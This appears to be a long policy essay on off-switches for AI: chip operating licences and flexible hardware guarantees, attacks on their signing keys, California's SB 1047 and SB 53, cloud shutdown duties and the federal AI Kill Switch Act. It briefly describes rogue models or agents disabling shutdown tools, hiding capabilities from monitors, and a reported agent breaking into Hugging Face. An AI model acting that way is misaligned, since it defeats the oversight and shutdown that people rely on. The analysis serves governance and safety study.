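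The paper reports no prototype. In April 2026, Ansari classified hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Even a successful design would have to be built into a new generation of chips, which would then have to replace older ones. Petrie concedes that the blocks could complicate chip design, that leading chipmakers would have to do much of the work, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use. Petrie expects chipmakers to control that last risk by testing the blocks as they test other ready-made components in a chip.

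### A second processor that enforces rules

A licence lets the issuer decide whether a chip runs, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also control which computations it runs. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a processor on each device that would check computations against rules, such as a limit on their size. The design is meant to prevent anyone from bypassing the check without permanently disabling the device, and to let those in charge change the rules without changing the hardware.

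*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a design for agreements between states that do not trust each other. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, inside a sealed enclosure, and has access to all the data and instructions that pass in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may also burn fuses that permanently disable the chip. This self-destruct mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

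The same hardware could give an outsider very different amounts of power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that in the mildest form, which is read-only, the processor only signs a certificate that the chip has met some condition, and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. In a stronger form, the processor blocks any training run above an agreed size, or any large run that lacks a licence. In the strongest, the chip needs a licence for all general use, which Petrie and colleagues call "effectively a remote off-switch".

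They distinguish rules, which are normally the same for everyone, from what they call discretionary mechanisms, which can single out one device or company. Licences and location restrictions belong to the second group. Location checks, the subject of the Chip Security Act, rely on a chip exchanging signals with a trusted server. If the chip stops working when it gets no reply, the server's owner can disable it by not answering.

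The proposal also contains a less obvious off-switch. To keep security up to date, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless its firmware was updated every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by not issuing one, even if no rule required a licence. Petrie and colleagues write that devices set up only for verification would give states no coercive power that they did not already have. That is true only if the devices can also run without the updates. CNAS's security module has the same problem because it would also block a chip with outdated firmware.

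No complete device exists. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected strong physical security to take several years and thought early versions might have to compromise on it. Researchers have prototyped one proposed use on existing hardware, a test of an AI model that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer. The prototype is useful evidence about verification, but it does not show that a chip can enforce a rule against an owner who is trying to break it.

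### A stop command and a lapsed licence

A chip's owner can block a shutdown message by unplugging the cable or shielding the building, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. None of these designs relies on sending such a message. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" that would let governments halt AI development on chips they had already allowed others to possess.

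CNAS distinguishes offline licensing from remote shutdown more firmly. It says that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that CNAS does not advocate one. A licence could make access to the chip predictable, because an operator who has been given 10^21 operations knows how much work the chip can still do. But the issuer can still refuse to renew the licence, for any reason or none, which gives it the same power as a stop command except for the delay. If it decides this at a random moment in an 11.6-day licence, a busy chip will run for another 5.8 days on average and then stop.

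The delay is still valuable because it gives an operator time to save work, complain or go to court, and gives everyone time to notice a mistake, much as Anderson and Fuloria wanted a fortnight's warning before a meter cut off a household. It also limits what an intruder at the issuer can do in a few hours. However, the protection depends on the length of the licence, which the issuer chooses. Petrie bases the calculations for the embedded off-switch on two licences per block per day, which limits the delay to about twelve hours. Governments that wanted the switch for emergencies would prefer short licences, while operators and anyone worried about network failures would prefer long ones. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection.

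If the outside party loses its key or its network, chips that rely on a stop command continue to run, while chips that need a licence all eventually stop. An operator might reduce the risk of a shutdown by saving up unused licences, but then the issuer could not stop the chips promptly. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an operator has used its old licences before granting more.

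The failure would be less severe if chips could do something useful without a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, an unlicensed chip could still run in a small cluster, or run programs that the authorities had permanently approved as safe. This would greatly reduce the issuer's power over ordinary users. But a loophole in the baseline would be hard to close, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a fix. RAND's 1 per cent is a cruder version of the same idea, and would be little help to a hospital or bank that needed the remaining 99 per cent.

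### What an attacker could do with the signing key

The proposals differ on who should hold the signing key. RAND would allow the chipmaker or a third party such as the US government to hold it. Petrie would rather not let chipmakers make licensing decisions, because they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but would let them distribute the licences. Others suggest a treaty body. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents, treats the choice as fundamental because whoever holds the key that the chips accept is in effect the governing authority.

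The licence key is a standing credential, so a thief who copied it could produce unlimited valid licences to run smuggled chips or to sell to others who had them. Lawful operators would not notice, because their chips would work as before. The public would lose whatever protection the licences gave. This is almost the reverse of the attack on smart meters, since a stolen licence key would not by itself switch off a data centre.

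To halt licensed chips, an attacker would have to stop genuine licences from reaching them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists two ways to do this: cutting the connection between the chips and the issuer, or destroying every copy of the signing key, which would disable the chips permanently. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Backups make loss less likely but theft more likely, because each copy must be guarded. An intruder could also alter the issuer's list of approved customers, without touching the key, so that the issuer's computers refused to renew the licences.

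In Petrie's firmware design, a thief with a stolen key might be able to disable lawful chips, an attack the paper does not list. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one's. If the thief signs a licence with the highest number the format allows and gets a chip to accept it, the chip will reject every genuine licence until someone repairs it. The thief would still have to deliver the licence, but an intruder on the manufacturer's distribution server might reach many chips at once. The embedded design prevents this attack because each block accepts only a licence made for its latest random number.

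The two designs also differ in how they could recover from the theft of the issuer's private key. In the firmware version, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update. This makes the manufacturer's own signing key more powerful than the issuer's, because anyone who stole it could install firmware that ignored licences or disabled the chip. The embedded design avoids depending on the manufacturer's key by building the issuer's public key into the circuit, but nobody can then replace it in an existing chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit how many one theft could affect.

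Signing would also be hard to supervise. For the embedded design, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. If every licence needs its own signature, the issuer would have to sign two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie recommends storing the key in a hardware security module, a device built to sign messages without revealing its key. This makes the key hard to copy, but the module would have to sign whatever the issuer's software sent it. Landau predicted the same problem for Apple, at a far smaller scale.

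### Requiring several signatures

The usual way to avoid having a single powerful key is to divide control among several parties. Petrie suggested requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence, and CNAS would let both governments and companies sign. Each signer would have its own key. Unlike Clipper's agents, the signers would never need to combine their secrets in one place, because the chip could check each signature separately.

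Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders works well against theft. If each keyholder has a 1 per cent chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With a single key it is 1 in 100. The benefit shrinks if thefts go unnoticed for years, because a thief can then collect keys over time.

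It works less well against the withholding of licences. If a licence needs *k* signatures from a group of *n*, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one, but *n* − *k* + 1 members can block a renewal by refusing to sign. With five signers, the choices include these:

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
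| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so better protection against forgery means weaker protection against refusal. Requiring every government to agree would let any one of them shut down the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares multiparty control to distributing a veto. States may want a veto over the start of a dangerous training run, but a veto over the continued running of every chip in another country is a much greater power. For that power, a majority rule or a generous baseline would be a better safeguard than unanimity.

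Petrie and colleagues discuss both a licence from any one of several governments and a licence from most or all of them. Both are still only proposals. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs and listed basic unsettled questions, including how to choose the signers and what should happen when one does not respond.

### Whether the licence exposes users' data

A plain operating licence gives the issuer no access to what a chip is computing. It contains an allowance and either an identifier or a random number, and the chip needs to reveal little else. The issuer would learn which chips an operator was using and roughly how heavily, and applicants might have to give the owner's name, purpose and location. This information is commercially sensitive, but the comparison with Clipper fails on this point because the key that signs licences cannot decrypt anything.

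With the embedded off-switch, each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of the chip. Petrie concedes that this may worry operators of isolated data centres, who try to let no data out. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an operator inspecting them could not tell whether a malicious chip had hidden something in them. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

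Flexible guarantees raise a more serious concern, because the guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. This access is meant to let it confirm a fact about the work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the rest. It can also encrypt data for a chosen recipient, and Petrie and colleagues mention a regulator as one possibility. Because the firmware can be updated, anyone able to sign an update might in principle make the processor send out the user's data. That would be exceptional access in the original sense. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that anyone can check it, and would require several states to approve changes. Both measures would make it hard to hide a change, provided the owner can inspect an update before the deadline for installing it.

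Most of the five questions therefore have unfavourable answers when a chip needs a licence for all general use. The licence is a control mechanism, and it gives the issuer direct technical power, because the issuer can stop the chip by doing nothing, without any act by the operator. The mechanism depends on a standing credential that may cover millions of chips. The operator can see the mechanism and gets warning of a refusal, but cannot remove it, because it is designed to work against an unwilling owner. A general operating licence is therefore exceptional access in the extended sense. A licence needed only for very large training runs gives the issuer the same kind of power over far fewer people.

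### The objections from NVIDIA and the Center for Data Innovation

NVIDIA published its statement against kill switches in August 2025. It pointed out that its graphics processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and game consoles, and argued that building a remote control into them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It likened the idea to buying a car for which "the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake". It said that good security uses many layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. NVIDIA contrasted kill switches with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that industry and governments hurried to fix after researchers discovered them. On its view, adding a weakness on purpose would be perverse.

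The argument about a single point of failure is sound for any design with one issuer and one key. Thousands of security blocks make the lock on the chip harder to break but don't protect the issuer. Other parts of the statement fit operating licences poorly. It describes controls that disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", but an operator who has to load a new licence every fortnight knows about the control. Consent is more doubtful, particularly if a government forces the update onto chips that people have already bought. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws that accidentally leaked data, and a licence check leaks none. The hackers who would gain most directly from a stolen licence key are those with smuggled chips to run, although the attacks on the issuer described above would justify NVIDIA's fear of a mass shutdown.

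Most of the proponents' papers predate NVIDIA's statement, but they address the scanners and consoles. CNAS would apply its mechanisms mainly to the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover, with perhaps some limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips if those also came under control. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. This narrow scope protects a game console, but it offers less protection to a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service for analysis. That service may run on the chips that need licences, and a very small share of the world's chips can support a large share of its AI services.

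In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro had replied to the RAND and CNAS proposals with a more political argument. Castro argued that the mechanisms would make American chips more expensive and less attractive, and that foreign customers would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. In Castro's view, American officials had warned about Chinese control over connected cars and port cranes in the United States, so they could hardly expect other countries to accept American control over their computers. Castro added that China had a stock of chips and was developing its own supply.

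Castro gives no figures for the cost, and 0.5 per cent of a chip's area does not suggest a large one, though design and testing would add to it. The objection about foreign control is much stronger. Even with all the technical safeguards, an American issuer could still stop a foreign data centre. Ansari, who takes the proposals seriously, also concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept it. Bringing in foreign signers would help only if the United States gave up the power to stop the chips on its own, and that power is what makes licences useful for enforcing its export controls.

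CNAS's best reply is that the United States might otherwise ban chip sales where the risk of smuggling is high. A buyer there could reasonably prefer a chip with a licence to no chip. But for a customer in an allied country who can already buy chips without conditions, a licence requirement only adds risk. The case for licences is therefore stronger as a condition of particular exports than as a rule for every chip.

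Castro was less troubled by RAND's other proposal, "fixed set", which would limit how many chips can communicate with each other at high speed. If the factory sets the limit permanently, no outside party keeps control of the chips afterwards. CNAS describes a version in which the exporter could update the limit as AI training methods change, but this would again require someone to keep a signing key.

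The locks may also fail against the people they are meant to stop, an objection NVIDIA did not make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best" and notes that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' features. Repairing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that engineers can check software and a chip's logical design far more rigorously than they can check a sealed enclosure. A smuggler who can break the lock escapes the licence, while honest operators still depend on the issuer for every renewal. An attack would matter much to national security only if it were cheap enough to repeat on thousands of chips, and nobody knows whether it would be, because there is no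 finished design to attack.

The proponents are fairly open about the risks of abuse. Petrie and colleagues write that a global system to control computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the devices very cheaply. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedom. CNAS concedes that some of the mechanisms it favours may turn out to be ineffective or counterproductive, so it recommends research and testing before it recommends any particular design. It names Clipper as an example of what to avoid.

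In September 2026 NVIDIA launched Sentry, a product that the press also called a kill switch. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reported that Sentry can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary. It acts on AI agents, not on the chips of an unwilling owner. *Nvidia Launches AI Agents Kill Switch* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that it gives companies that use agents tighter control over them. This fits NVIDIA's earlier exception for features that users control.

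## Shutdown capability held by the developer

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the developer of a very large AI model to be able to shut the model down, but would not have given any official that ability. An operating licence, by contrast, lets an outside issuer stop someone else's chips. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. An early analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the required capability a "kill switch", as did the European Audiovisual Observatory.

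### What the final text required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

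The bill defined a "full shutdown" as the end of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model controlled by a developer
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer

Derivatives included plain copies of a model and copies combined with other software. An earlier draft exempted derivatives from most of the bill, and the committee noticed that a developer could have escaped its duties by copying a model onto different machines. The final wording closed that gap but may have opened a smaller one, probably through a drafting error. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so some cheaper versions might have fallen outside the shutdown duty. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi considered the original developer responsible for the cheaper versions.

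Before training began, the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". The early deadline makes sense because a developer might need to stop the training run. The bill did not define "promptly" or "controlled", and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill prescribed no method. Nor did the bill require deletion, so a developer could keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and restart the model later.

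When using the switch, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Its written safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol and could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The state's Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

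The bill let the developer choose the conditions for a shutdown and set no minimum list, but the developer had to implement its protocol as written. For example, a developer that promised to shut down a model that copied itself to outside computers would have broken the law by leaving that model running. A drawback of publishing the conditions is that an attacker can use them to try to trigger a shutdown, though the bill did not require shutdowns to be automatic.

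### Who could order a shutdown

Only the developer could carry out a shutdown under this duty. The state Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, but the developer's own staff would have had to carry it out.

Earlier drafts explicitly allowed a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final August text mentioned neither order. It still let a court grant an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably have ordered a developer to stop a dangerous model. It also no longer required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction.

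That condition still applied to the main fines. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer that failed to build the capability, without causing harm or an imminent risk, might have faced an injunction but not one of these fines.

### How a developer stops a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. Shutting down the model takes several actions, because a large developer may run it in many places at once.

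A training run uses thousands of chips, managed by a scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines. Engineers stop the run by cancelling its job. They must also turn off any automatic restart, because the training system regularly saves its progress and may resume from the last saved copy if it registers the stop as a fault. If it saves every hour, an immediate stop loses at most an hour of work, so a mistaken halt is a fairly minor setback.

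Stopping a model that is already in use is harder. Each inference server, a machine that answers requests, holds a copy of the weights in its chips' memory. The quickest measure is usually to block requests at the gateway, which checks customers' accounts and passes their requests to the servers. But the company's own researchers and AI agents may reach the model by another route, so engineers must also shut down the servers. Here too, they must change the settings of the software that manages the servers, or it will replace each one that stops.

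Revoking access keys stops customers' programs from reaching the model and staff accounts from starting new copies. An AI agent may also hold keys to outside services, such as a customer's email or code storage, and the developer may be unable to cancel those keys if the customer issued them. A program that an agent has already written and started on another computer will keep running after the model stops.

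The last task is to find the other copies, which may be in internal test systems or on the clouds of partner companies that sell access to the model. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved servers. Withdrawing the key prevents new copies from starting, but a server that has already loaded the weights keeps running until someone stops it. To stop copies on a partner's machines, the developer needs either administrative access or a partner that responds quickly. A shutdown capability therefore depends largely on keeping an accurate list of copies and rehearsing the procedure.

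### Applying the five questions

The bill would have given neither California nor anyone else outside the company a technical route into any model. Officials could have read the developer's documents, but not the model's weights or its users' data, and they could not have stopped a server. The developer would have known about the switch, having built it, and could have decided when to use it, but could not lawfully have removed it. Under the test, the state would have had power by legal order, and the mechanism would not have been exceptional access even in the extended sense.

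The number of systems that one credential could shut down is more worrying. Engineers at any company that hosts a model already have accounts that can stop its servers. A duty to act promptly might have encouraged developers to combine these powers in a single tool, and a thief or angry employee who had access to it could have cut off every customer at once. The bill required reasonable protection against unauthorised access to a model and misuse of it, but had no specific rule about guarding the shutdown tool. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger and need not add much delay.

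The committee described the duty as building shutdown capabilities for "rogue models", and such a model could use the same accounts to prevent a shutdown. A developer that lets AI agents manage its servers would have to keep the shutdown tool out of their reach, since an agent with the right permissions could disable the tool or start new copies of the model.

The answers are less clear when a cloud company runs a copy of the model and sells access to its own customers. If the developer can stop that copy remotely, it is an outsider with direct technical power over part of the cloud company's service, but if it has to ask the cloud company to act, it has only its contractual rights. The bill doesn't define "controlled", which could cover both arrangements or only the first. The April draft expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text left the phrase out.

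Either way, the bill did not require a developer to take control of copies it did not already control, so it did not mandate remote shutdown switches in other companies' data centres. This limit also gave developers a reason to hand over control of copies, because they would no longer have to be able to shut those copies down.

### Customers who depend on the model

A hospital or power company that builds a service on a hosted model would lose that service in a full shutdown and has no technical way to refuse. From its point of view, the developer is an outsider with direct technical power over the service. The developer has this power even without SB 1047, since it can already withdraw a model for commercial reasons or suspend an account. A breakdown at the developer can also interrupt the service. A customer's only protections are its contract and a backup.

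The bill would have changed the customer's position in small ways. Customers could have read the published conditions and planned for them, which is more than many suppliers offer. But a developer with a well-rehearsed procedure for stopping everything at once could do more damage by mistake. The duty to consider critical infrastructure was weak protection, because a developer could have considered a hospital's needs and shut the model down anyway. The duty did not require the developer to warn customers, keep essential services running or compensate anyone.

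The delays that Anderson and Fuloria recommended for electricity meters would not work well here, because the bill demanded a prompt shutdown. A staged procedure might have met both aims. The developer could first stop training and block the riskiest uses, then give essential services time to switch to another model. The bill did not rule this out, although it required the developer to be able to stop everything.

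The bill's safety duties did not apply where they would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract, so a federal agency, unlike other customers, might have been able to insist on a service that the developer could not cut off.

### Open weights and the limit to controlled copies

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot receive a shutdown command. A developer could add a remote switch to the software that runs the file, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use different software. The developer of an open-weights model therefore could not have met a duty to stop every copy. Since the capability had to exist before training, such a duty might in effect have banned open-weights models above the threshold.

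An early print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dated 16 April, came close to imposing that duty. It covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be read to mean anyone at all. It did allow a developer to avoid the shutdown duty if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. The wording then changed three times:

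| Version in 2024 | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
| 5 June | All copies and derivatives held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except models under certain standard licences |
| 18 June, committee amendments | The covered model, and derivatives controlled by a developer |
| August, final | The covered model and its derivatives, both only if controlled by a developer |

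The exception in the 5 June version covered models released under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately. This seems to have meant open licences, which offer everyone the same terms. In comments quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". It complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for later uses they could not control.

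The committee replied with simpler wording and explained that a developer could put the capability in the hardware used to train or run a model, so that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Its amendments limited derivatives to those under the developer's control, but attached no such limit to "a covered model". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the limit probably protected people who had downloaded one. The August text settled the question by applying the limit to the covered model as well. The committee also abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so the duty applied to fewer copies but to every covered model.

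The final wording fully resolved the objection that developers would have to stop copies beyond their reach, but not the chamber's complaint about liability, which it wanted to fall on the user who intended the harm. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, whether or not it controlled them, from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. An open-weights developer would not have had to switch off a downloaded copy, but the Attorney General might have sued it for publishing the weights.

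Some opponents would not have accepted any definition of shutdown. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a collection of objections and replies, identifies a "fundamental conflict" with people who wanted the freedom to train highly capable future models and release their weights. They objected to restrictions on release, which have little to do with key escrow.

Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled also made it less effective as a safety measure. If thieves stole a model's weights, a full shutdown would have cut off paying customers and left the thieves' copy running. The bill gave operators of large computing clusters their own shutdown duty, but a thief with enough private hardware would have escaped that too. The developer's shutdown capability would have been most useful against a malfunction or misuse of a model that was still on machines the developer controlled.

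### What SB 53 kept

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety rules but objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the model copies they owned and controlled. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by saying that it could not. *SB 53 FAQs* described the draft as requiring an emergency shutdown procedure for models under the developer's control, a stronger requirement than the one the committee described.

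The legislature later dropped even the shutdown disclosure requirement. In September, a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reported that the legislature had simplified the disclosure requirements to meet opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), does not require developers to have a shutdown capability or to say whether one exists. The nearest provision requires large developers to describe how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

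A voluntary commitment can still have legal force under SB 53. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework commits the developer to shutting down a model in certain circumstances, ignoring that commitment could lead to a penalty. But the developer may remove the commitment if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

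Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act left out shutdown. The committee compared the two bills in July 2025, when New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not yet signed it. The committee listed safety protocols, incident reports and audits in the New York bill, but no shutdown duty. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act has since revived the idea.

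## Shutdown ordered by a government or carried out by a cloud operator

SB 1047 would also have imposed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing power. Many developers train and run their models on a cloud company's machines, so the cloud company may be able to stop a model when its developer can't or won't. Since the veto, politicians in Washington and London have proposed letting a government minister order a shutdown. In June 2026, the US government caused a shutdown without any such law.

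### The duty on computing clusters

The final text that the California Legislature passed defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, the smallest cluster would reach the bill's threshold for a covered model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

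A real training run would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company had to check who the customer was and what the work was for. Section 22604(a)(6) also required the company to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The clause did not specify "covered models", so it apparently applied to the customer's smaller models too.

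A cloud company can shut down a customer's machines without the customer's help. It suspends the customer's account so that no new machines can start, then cuts the running machines off from the network. It can switch them off through a management controller, a small separate computer in each server that still works if the server's main software has crashed or does not respond to commands. The customer loses any unsaved work.

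The clause had fewer safeguards than the developer's own duty. The cloud company did not have to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and the exception for federal contracts did not apply to it. The penalties were much smaller, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Government-run supercomputers were probably exempt, since the bill defined a "person" to include only private individuals and organisations.

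To the customer, the cloud company is an outsider with direct technical power, and its administrators' accounts are standing credentials that may reach thousands of customers. This is exceptional access in the extended sense, but SB 1047 would not have created it, because anyone who runs software on a rented machine already depends on the owner not to switch it off. The bill would have made cloud companies more ready to use that power.

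The bill would have given California itself little power to shut down models. It did not specify when a cloud company had to use its switch, and the Attorney General could sue only over a violation. A cloud company that had built the switch and followed the other rules would not have violated the bill, so the state probably could not have ordered it to stop a customer's model.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

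The federal bill does include a power to give orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, so the bill will have a well-placed sponsor if it has to be reintroduced in January.

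The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

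The company need not have developed the system. The bill could cover a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model, or a large software company that builds a product on one. It would not cover a new company with a very capable model and little revenue, a developer that only publishes weights and sells no hosted service, or a model that a developer uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

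These limits may change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill's enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how developers release their weights. Only personal, academic and other non-commercial uses have a fixed exemption.

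### What those companies would have to build

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model answers requests
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The list does not include training, which SB 1047 covered expressly. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says that developers would also have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating this. The Secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure, though the bill requires no particular protection for it, and a graduated scheme in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its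 capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital would be much better off moving to a backup or an earlier version than facing a sudden stop.

Under the third and most unusual ability on the list, either the company or the Secretary could identify the user or pattern of use to suspend. The reason could be the risk of a serious AI incident or the risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". The second reason covers minor offences and breaches of a company's own rules, which have little to do with losing control of an AI system.

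It is unclear how freely the Secretary could use this clause. Read literally, it only requires companies to be able to suspend a user whom the Secretary names. The power to order a suspension is in a separate clause, which applies only after an incident. But the yearly rules could blur this distinction by setting up a routine process for sending names to companies. The department would also need someone to give it data about what users were doing before it could identify a suspicious pattern of use.

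The timetable is also odd, because the department's deadline for publishing voluntary standards on shutting systems down would be 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the binding rules. Companies might have to build the switch before they saw the government's advice on how to build it.

### Emergency orders and appeals

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill counts any of these events as a covered incident, provided it happens outside structured testing:

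- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

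Unintended harm must be very serious to count, but the last item has no minimum level of harm. The bill gives examples, such as a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but does not limit the definition to them. An agent that misunderstood its instructions and reorganized the wrong folder might qualify. The main limit is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would rule out a national shutdown over such a minor error.

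The incident must also have already happened, so the Secretary could not use this clause to stop a model merely because tests suggested it was dangerous or someone had found a way around its safeguards.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out and preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatically recorded data about how a system is running). It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered.

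The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. That court might be able to pause the order during its review, since federal courts often can and the bill does not prevent it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when a model may restart.

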